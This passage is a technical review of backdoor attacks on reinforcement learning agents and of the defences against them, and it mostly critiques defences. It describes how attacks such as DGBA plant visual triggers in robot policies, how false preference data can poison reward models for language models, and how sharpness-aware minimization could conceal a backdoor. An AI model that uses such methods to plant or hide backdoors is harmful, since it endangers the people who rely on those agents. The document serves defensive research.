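The loss landscape describes how the loss changes as the weights change. If it is sharp, a small change in the weights can increase the loss a lot. Ma and colleagues measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a loss of 50x², where x is a single weight, this value is 100, and moving x from 0 to 0.1 increases the loss by 0.5. For a loss of 0.5x², the value is 1, and the same move increases the loss by 0.005.

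Across the researchers' experiments, backdoor attacks widened the range of sharpness values by 635%, compared with 99% for the size of the weights and 19% for the effective rank. They think this happens because the network has to learn a strong response from a few transitions with large false rewards, which causes abrupt changes in a small part of the network.

Watching for unusual sharpness during training has been proposed as a way to detect backdoors, but no detector was tested. Sharpness ranged from about −2 to 3 on one backdoor task and from about −26,000 to 36,000 on another, so no single threshold would suit both. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also reduced the sharpness caused by the attacks to about 2% of its usual level, so it could hide a backdoor while making it stronger.

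### From stamped pixels to a printed patch

In these simulated tests, the trigger always has exactly the value the adversary chose, whereas a printed patch on the floor looks larger or smaller as a robot moves, and its colours change with the light. Huang and colleagues also point out that the adversary controls only part of what the robot senses. Their TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had a camera and a laser scanner, and its policy received one image and 36 distances at each step. The same patch might appear next to a wall on one run and in an open space on the next. A policy trained with one fixed patch can learn to respond only when the distances resemble those it saw during training.

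The DGBA attack starts with a trained navigation policy and trains it further in simulation. At the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, it adds a patch to the lower part of the image. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step, generates a different patch each time. The attack varies the patches' size, brightness and contrast, and sometimes covers part of them. It trains the policy directly to output a target command, such as "turn right" or "stop". The adversary then prints one of the generated patches and puts it on the robot's route.

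Huang and colleagues' attack leaves the rewards unchanged, so it isn't transition tampering in the strict sense. They describe an adversary who can only add visual triggers to a small part of the training data, but their algorithm also adds its own training objective, which requires control over how the policy learns.

The table gives the share of real-robot trials in which the attack succeeded. The figures in brackets are the share of trigger-free trials in which the robot reached its goal.

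| Attack | Agent trained with PPO | Agent trained with TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – (91.1%) | – (93.4%) |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% (85.6%) | 43.9% (82.5%) |
| BadRL | 57.0% (87.3%) | 46.5% (88.2%) |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% (88.7%) | 11.9% (87.9%) |
| DGBA | 83.5% (89.1%) | 76.3% (90.7%) |

Rathbun and colleagues had already used Daze to cause crashes with real robots, but reported success rates only from simulation. Huang and colleagues add success rates measured on hardware, which show that a backdoor can work often enough on real robots to be dangerous. Their results are less reliable for comparing attacks, because the paper doesn't give the number of trials or the variation between them. It also doesn't report how often an unpoisoned robot would perform the target behaviour near the patch, which matters when the target is to keep driving straight, since an unpoisoned robot might do that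 anyway.

Each part of DGBA contributed to its success on the PPO agent. Its success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch instead of generated ones, to 51.6% when the altered steps were chosen at random, and to 56.7% without the variations in size and appearance. Altering 15% of the steps instead of 5% raised the success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trigger-free trials.

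The laser readings may explain the drop with a fixed patch, but the diffusion model also learns which patches produce the target command, so its patches may just have been better triggers. A test on a robot with only a camera would help separate the two explanations. DGBA may also have outperformed the other attacks because it trains the target command directly, while the others had to teach it through rewards. Huang and colleagues describe SleeperNets as choosing critical states, but the published algorithm picks steps at random, so their version may differ from the original.

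### What about language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Ma and colleagues note that researchers have extended poisoning to this kind of training, including by inserting false preferences into the data. As in transition tampering, the adversary falsifies the evidence about which behaviour earns a reward, but the false data enter one stage earlier and influence every reward the reward model later gives.

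The success rates in this section come from games, control tasks and robots, and there are reasons to doubt that they would carry over to language models. A language model chooses each word or part of a word from tens of thousands of possibilities, so a particular target action may be very rare. Language models are also usually already trained when reinforcement learning starts, and Ma and colleagues found it much harder to add backdoors to already trained networks on the simulated robots. However, the different methods of training language models could make them easier or harder to backdoor.

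## Can a defender detect or remove the backdoor?

A defender who ran the training still has the records and can search them for altered transitions. Someone who bought or downloaded the agent has only the agent. Someone who uses it through another company's interface can only watch what it does and perhaps overrule it. The defences below suit different defenders and rely on different assumptions about the trigger.

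### Searching the training data

Kiourti and colleagues tested defences that other researchers had designed for image classifiers. Two of these compare the activations of the network's last layer to find training samples that the network handles unusually, because a trigger may produce the same output through different activations.

Activation clustering collects the samples that produce the same output and sorts their activations into two groups. If the network has a backdoor, one group should contain the poisoned samples. On a Breakout agent with TrojDRL's targeted backdoor, the method found no separate group. Only 20,000 of the 80 million training samples were poisoned, so a random selection of 10,000 would contain two or three.

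The method still failed when 10% of the samples were poisoned. The agent apparently chose the target action on clean screens for two different reasons. The method's two groups reflected those reasons, and the poisoned samples fell into one of the groups. With three groups, the poisoned samples did separate from the clean ones, but Kiourti and colleagues could tell only because they knew which samples they had altered.

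The other method, spectral signatures, deletes the samples with the most anomalous activations and retrains the network on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues rejected it without testing it. They argued that the defender has no labels for retraining an agent like a classifier, and that retraining it by reinforcement learning would return it to an environment that may poison it again. If the agent was trained on a fixed dataset, the defender can avoid this problem by deleting suspect transitions and retraining on the rest, but still has to find them first.

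Both methods also require the training data, which a dishonest outsourced trainer would hardly hand over intact.

### Checking the records by replay

A defender who controls the training can also check individual records. A range check covers only the rewards, while replaying a step in the simulator tests the whole record. To replay a step, the defender saves the simulator's internal state before the step, restores it later, takes the recorded action and compares the result with the record.

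In the earlier Breakout example, Q-Incept relabels a successful move to the left as "right". When a defender replays this step, the screen has no trigger, the paddle moves right instead of left, and the reward is 0 instead of 1. Replay can therefore expose the relabelled action as well as the trigger and the false reward.

The defender doesn't have to replay every step. If a share q of the records is altered, the chance of finding at least one among n random records is

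1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At Q-Incept's poisoning rate of 0.3% on Atari games, replaying about 1,000 randomly chosen transitions gives a 95% chance of including at least one altered transition. At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, it takes about 12,000 replays to reach the same chance, still a tiny part of the training run. At the 0.001% that SleeperNets used on Breakout, it takes about 300,000. These are estimates from the poisoning rates, and a real check would also have to rule out mismatches that tampering didn't cause.

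Replay has several other limits:

- The saved state must include everything that affects the next step, such as the random number generator. The four images that the agent sees are not enough, and nobody can rewind a physical robot.
- Two actions sometimes have the same result. If the paddle is already against the right-hand wall, "right" and "stay still" look identical, so only the trigger or the reward would give the alteration away.
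- The defender needs a simulator that the adversary didn't build. A malicious simulator like the one in Daze could repeat its own tampering during the replay.
- In SCAB, the malicious opponent only plays the game, so every record is genuine and would pass.

A less demanding safeguard is a keyed checksum, a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute. The environment attaches one to each transition, and the learning algorithm verifies it before using the transition. This would catch an intruder who edits the buffer without the key. It would miss changes made before the environment computes the checksum, and an intruder who controls the whole training server could probably find the key.

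### Working back to the trigger

Neural Cleanse, another classifier defence, needs only the finished network and some clean inputs. For each possible output, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network produce that output on almost any input. An output with an unusually small patch is probably the target of a backdoor.

On a Breakout agent with TrojDRL's targeted backdoor, Neural Cleanse found a patch close to the real trigger, and Kiourti and colleagues thought a defender would recognise it as a trigger. With the untargeted backdoor, Neural Cleanse produced a different patch for each of the four actions, and none was the real trigger. The method assumes that the trigger leads to one particular action, but the untargeted trigger leads to many.

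A defender who finds the trigger may still be unable to remove the backdoor. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) used Neural Cleanse to repair a Breakout agent that scored 22.9 without the trigger and 16.3 with it. After the repair, it scored 8.2 without the trigger and 6.5 with it. Yu and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse seriously damaged ordinary play in Breakout and didn't protect against the trigger.

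### Training an opponent to find the trigger

When the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, as in BACKDOORL, there is no patch to reconstruct. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, therefore train an opponent to search for the moves while the suspect agent's weights stay fixed:

1. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a simulated human or 40 against a simulated ant. On each step, its reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward.
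2. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps, because a triggered agent can take a while to fail.
3. If the suspect agent falls over or earns abnormally little in that time, the opponent gets a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it gets a penalty of 1,000.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each kind. They report that the method identified all of them correctly when they repeated the search from several random starting conditions. A single search often failed, with success rates as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids.

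They also say that three starting conditions are enough to detect every backdoor. But the hardest agents must need more, because at a success rate of 11.6%, three independent searches would find a trigger only 31% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would take about 25 searches.

To remove the backdoor, a defender takes the episodes in which the agent failed and finds a better action for each step. The agent then learns to imitate both the corrected episodes and ordinary ones. The repaired agent's winning rate was at least 3% higher than after the fine-tuning tried in BACKDOORL. On one graphics card, a full search took about six hours and the repair close to two more.

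PolicyCleanse assumes that the trigger consists of an opponent's moves and soon greatly reduces the agent's reward. Guo and colleagues tested it only on BACKDOORL and two variants, in which the triggered agent moves randomly or stands still. PolicyCleanse doesn't search for patches in the observation, which most transition-tampering attacks use as triggers.

### BIRD and SHINE

BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) deal with both kinds of trigger. Each reconstructs the trigger, then retrains the agent to stop responding to it. According to Chen and colleagues, BIRD also suppresses the neurons that are sensitive to the backdoor. SHINE works in an environment where the trigger is active and examines complete episodes to find which steps and which part of the observation are responsible. Both methods need access to the agent's weights, and BIRD also needs clean data.

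Yu and colleagues compared them with several other defences on agents they had backdoored with TrojDRL. The table gives average scores with the trigger and, in brackets, without it. The time includes running 1,000 test episodes. State sanitisation and BehaviorGuard, Yu and colleagues' own method, are explained below.

| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
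| None | 33 (445) | 114 (722) | 141 (1,663) | 14 minutes |
| Ordinary retraining | 309 (435) | 752 (762) | – | – |
| BIRD | 404 (478) | 653 (626) | 1,631 (1,684) | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 571 (506) | 952 (880) | – | 6.8 hours |
| State sanitisation | 221 (212) | 429 (282) | 825 (902) | 2.2 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 518 (465) | 783 (775) | 1,656 (1,673) | 35 minutes |

SHINE did best on the first two games, where its agents outscored the original agent without a trigger, perhaps because the extra training also improved their play. Both methods did worse against an attack with limited rewards, modelled on Q-Incept. On a scale where 0 is the undefended agent and 1 is full recovery, SHINE's score fell from 1.07 on the ordinary attacks to 0.72 on this one, and BIRD's fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Yu and colleagues explain that both methods look for abnormal rewards, which this kind of attack suppresses.

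SHINE's results may also be hard to repeat. Chen and colleagues ran its official code on Atari games, tuned the settings and exchanged emails with its first author, but they couldn't reach the published performance and left SHINE out of their comparison.

### Making an offline agent forget

If a defender identifies the poisoned part of a dataset after training, retraining from scratch may take too much computation. TrajDeleter, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, is designed to make an offline agent forget chosen trajectories while keeping what it learned from the rest. It doesn't look for the trigger, so it requires no assumptions about the trigger's form, but the defender has to specify which trajectories to forget.

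Removing a backdoor by making the agent forget whole trajectories is very difficult with an attack like BAFFLE, which alters 10% of the transitions at random. A trajectory of 1,000 steps would contain about 100 altered transitions, so practically every trajectory in the file would be affected, and forgetting them all would leave nothing. The defender would have to identify individual altered transitions, and anyone who can do that may prefer to correct the file and train again.

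### Cleaning what the agent sees

The remaining defences leave the agent as it is and work while it runs. The state sanitisation that Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2022 changes each observation before the agent sees it. The defender first records observations in a clean environment and computes their mean μ and covariance, which shows how the numbers in the state vary together. The eigenvectors of the covariance are the directions of this variation. The defender keeps the directions with the most variation as the columns of a matrix U, and replaces each new observation s with

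ŝ = μ + U Uᵀ (s − μ)

The projection of s is the closest point to s in the clean subspace, the set of observations that can be produced by combining the directions in which clean observations vary. Suppose a state has three numbers, where the first two vary freely in clean play and the third is always 0. If a trigger changes (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 5), the projection changes it back to (2, 1, 0). TrojDRL's square is similar if the corner it covers never changes in clean play.

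*ORAN-DEFEND* explains why this works. Projecting the triggered state gives the projection of the clean state plus the projection of Δ, where Δ is what the trigger adds to the state. When Δ lies entirely outside the clean subspace, its projection is zero, so the defence removes it completely. The protection weakens as less of Δ lies outside that subspace.

The method therefore assumes that the trigger lies outside the normal variation of the observations and that the subspace keeps everything the agent needs to play. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), which also uses a safe subspace, adds the condition that a small change in the state can cause only a proportionally small change in the policy. Such a condition is useful here because the defender estimates the subspace from a limited sample, so the estimate is never exact.

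*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes a test in which the defender used 32,768 samples and kept 20,000 directions. The agent then played normally, and a simple trigger no longer worked. But researchers have shown that some defences, including this one, fail against triggers that the defences' designers didn't anticipate.

Later results conflict on how much state sanitisation lowers the clean score. On Breakout, Yu and colleagues measured a drop from 445 to 212, while Chen and colleagues measured a drop from 22.9 to 21.5. Chen and colleagues ended each episode after 550 steps, so small errors in the projected screens had less time to add up. The number of clean samples doesn't explain the difference, since Yu and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 and Chen and colleagues used 12,000.

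For both BIRD and state sanitisation, Chen and colleagues list exactly the same averages and standard deviations with and without the trigger. They may have measured each repaired agent only once and entered the result twice.

Sanitisation also slows the agent down. Yu and colleagues needed 77 minutes to run 1,000 episodes with it, compared with 14 minutes without any defence. *ORAN-DEFEND* uses the same calculation for detection as well, raising an alarm when an observation is too far from its projection.

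### Plan2Cleanse: searching and replanning

Like PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse looks for moves that make the suspect agent fail, but it doesn't train an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many sequences of moves and explores the promising ones most, which here are those that lower the suspect agent's reward. When the moves are continuous, the search sometimes tries a random move from the whole range and otherwise picks one close to the best found so far.

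Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated robots and a simulated mobile network. For each, they used BACKDOORL's approach to plant backdoors in ten agents. The table gives the share of starting conditions in which a method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Suspect agent | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
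| Network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Plan2Cleanse's advantage was clearest where the trigger worked least reliably. On the ant, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves, so that result is weak evidence about whether training an opponent helps. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents and raised no false alarms in 100,000 episodes with noise added to the rewards.

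After the search, the defender keeps a list of dangerous moves. If an opponent makes a similar move while the agent is in use, Plan2Cleanse simulates several possible responses and carries out the one with the highest predicted return. Otherwise the agent acts as usual. In the humanoid game, this raised the triggered agent's winning rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. That is higher than a clean agent's 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which could help any agent. In the ant game, the triggered agent won 31.3% of the time with Plan2Cleanse, compared with 40.3% after repair by PolicyCleanse.

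For Atari games, where the trigger is a patch, Chen and colleagues changed the search by dividing the screen into 49 squares and painting over one at a time. If only one of the squares changed the agent's action when covered, it got a vote. The square with the most votes was the suspected location of the trigger.

The Plan2Cleanse tests used Atari backdoors planted with the SleeperNets procedure, so they are among the few tests of a defence against dynamic rewards. With the trigger in a quarter of the frames, the undefended Pong agent scored 0.03 on average, where 1 means winning every point. With Plan2Cleanse it scored 0.95. In Breakout, with the trigger in a fifth of the frames, the defence raised the score from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 without the trigger. The defence didn't change scores when the trigger was absent. The defended Pong score fell to 0.75 when the trigger patch grew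 from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 pixels.

The Atari search has only a narrow margin against false alarms. For one trigger pattern, the correct square got 14 of 15 votes from 1,000 frames. In a clean agent shown the trigger, the leading square got 9 of 18. Chen and colleagues treat the second result as harmless because 9 votes is not a majority. But their stated rule accepts any single square with the most votes, so the clean agent would probably have counted as backdoored.

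Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator that can start from the agent's current situation, but not the agent's weights or clean training data. Each replanned action required about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots, 600 to 1,000 for the Atari games and 50 for the network, where it took 26 milliseconds. A fast-moving robot might not have time to replan. The method also assumes that a sequence of moves will noticeably lower the agent's reward, or that a patch fits within a small area of the screen.

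### BehaviorGuard: watching the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard makes no attempt to find the trigger. Yu and colleagues observed that a backdoor changes the probabilities a policy gives to its actions, and they measure this change at every step. From clean runs, the defender computes the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each action's probability p_k. The drift score of a step is

½ · Σ ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

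Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a mean probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.25. If the trigger makes the agent certain of one action, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and the score is 6.25.

A clean agent can also be certain, for example when only one move will save the ball. The score doesn't take the situation into account, so BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five steps in a row exceed its threshold, which is set so that 5% of clean steps exceed it. It then replaces the agent's action half of the time with a reference action, the one the agent most often took at the same point in clean runs.

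BehaviorGuard judges a whole episode by combining its average drift with the share of steps that have rare scores. The threshold is again set so that 5% of clean runs raise a false alarm.

Yu and colleagues say that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present. A defender could use this drift to find a dormant backdoor, but only by comparing the suspect agent with a clean one. If the defender uses the suspect agent's own runs as the reference, those runs already include any permanent drift, so the defender can detect only the change that occurs when the trigger becomes active.

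BehaviorGuard recovered almost all of the agents' performance against every attack tested: TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, the attack with limited rewards, attacks whose triggers unfold over several steps, and MARNet, an attack on cooperating agents. It scored 1.09 on the recovery scale against the attack with limited rewards, where BIRD and SHINE had struggled. On BACKDOORL, a version of BehaviorGuard adapted to competitive games caught 88% to 92% of triggered runs with a 1% false alarm rate.

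The Breakout score of 518 in the earlier table is surprisingly high, because the reference action depends on the time and not on where the ball is, and half of the agent's actions remain uncorrected after the guard intervenes. This score could be possible if every game unfolds in nearly the same way, but Yu and colleagues don't examine that explanation. They acknowledge that the reference runs may need updating when the opponents or the policy change.

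BehaviorGuard takes little time to run. The clean runs took 19 minutes, and the 1,000 test episodes took 16 minutes instead of 14. It needs the action probabilities, which a company offering access to an agent might not reveal. It requires no assumptions about the form of the trigger, but it does require the trigger to change the agent's behaviour for several steps.

### PolicyGuard and the cost of false alarms

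*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) needs only the states and actions. Guo and Huang record 20,000 clean episodes and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the reward and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is low for behaviour similar to the clean episodes and high for unfamiliar behaviour, so they use it as a warning signal.

The model takes a complete episode as input, but the defender has to judge each step before knowing what comes next. Guo and Huang therefore attach the later parts of recorded clean episodes to the steps seen so far. They compute the uncertainty for each combined episode and average the middle half of the results. The method worked best with more than 64 combined episodes.

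Detection is measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on TrojDRL and 0.859 on BACKDOORL, while SHINE averaged 0.819 and 0.796 respectively. STRIP, a classifier defence that also needs the action probabilities, did better than both on TrojDRL, with 0.900.

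Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard detected 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout, with false alarm rates of 10.1% and 9.7%. Guo and Huang drew their test steps evenly from clean and backdoored behaviour, but in real use the trigger may be rare, as it was in BadRL's Breakout test. If 5 of 1,000 steps contained the trigger, PolicyGuard would, at its Breakout rates, catch about 4 of them and raise about 97 false alarms, so 96% of its warnings would be wrong.

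A user could hardly stop the agent at every warning, but might switch it to a safe default action if one exists. The method also assumes that triggered behaviour differs from anything in the clean episodes, but an agent without a backdoor would also look unfamiliar in an unusual situation. Detection became much less accurate when Guo and Huang added strong random noise to the observations.
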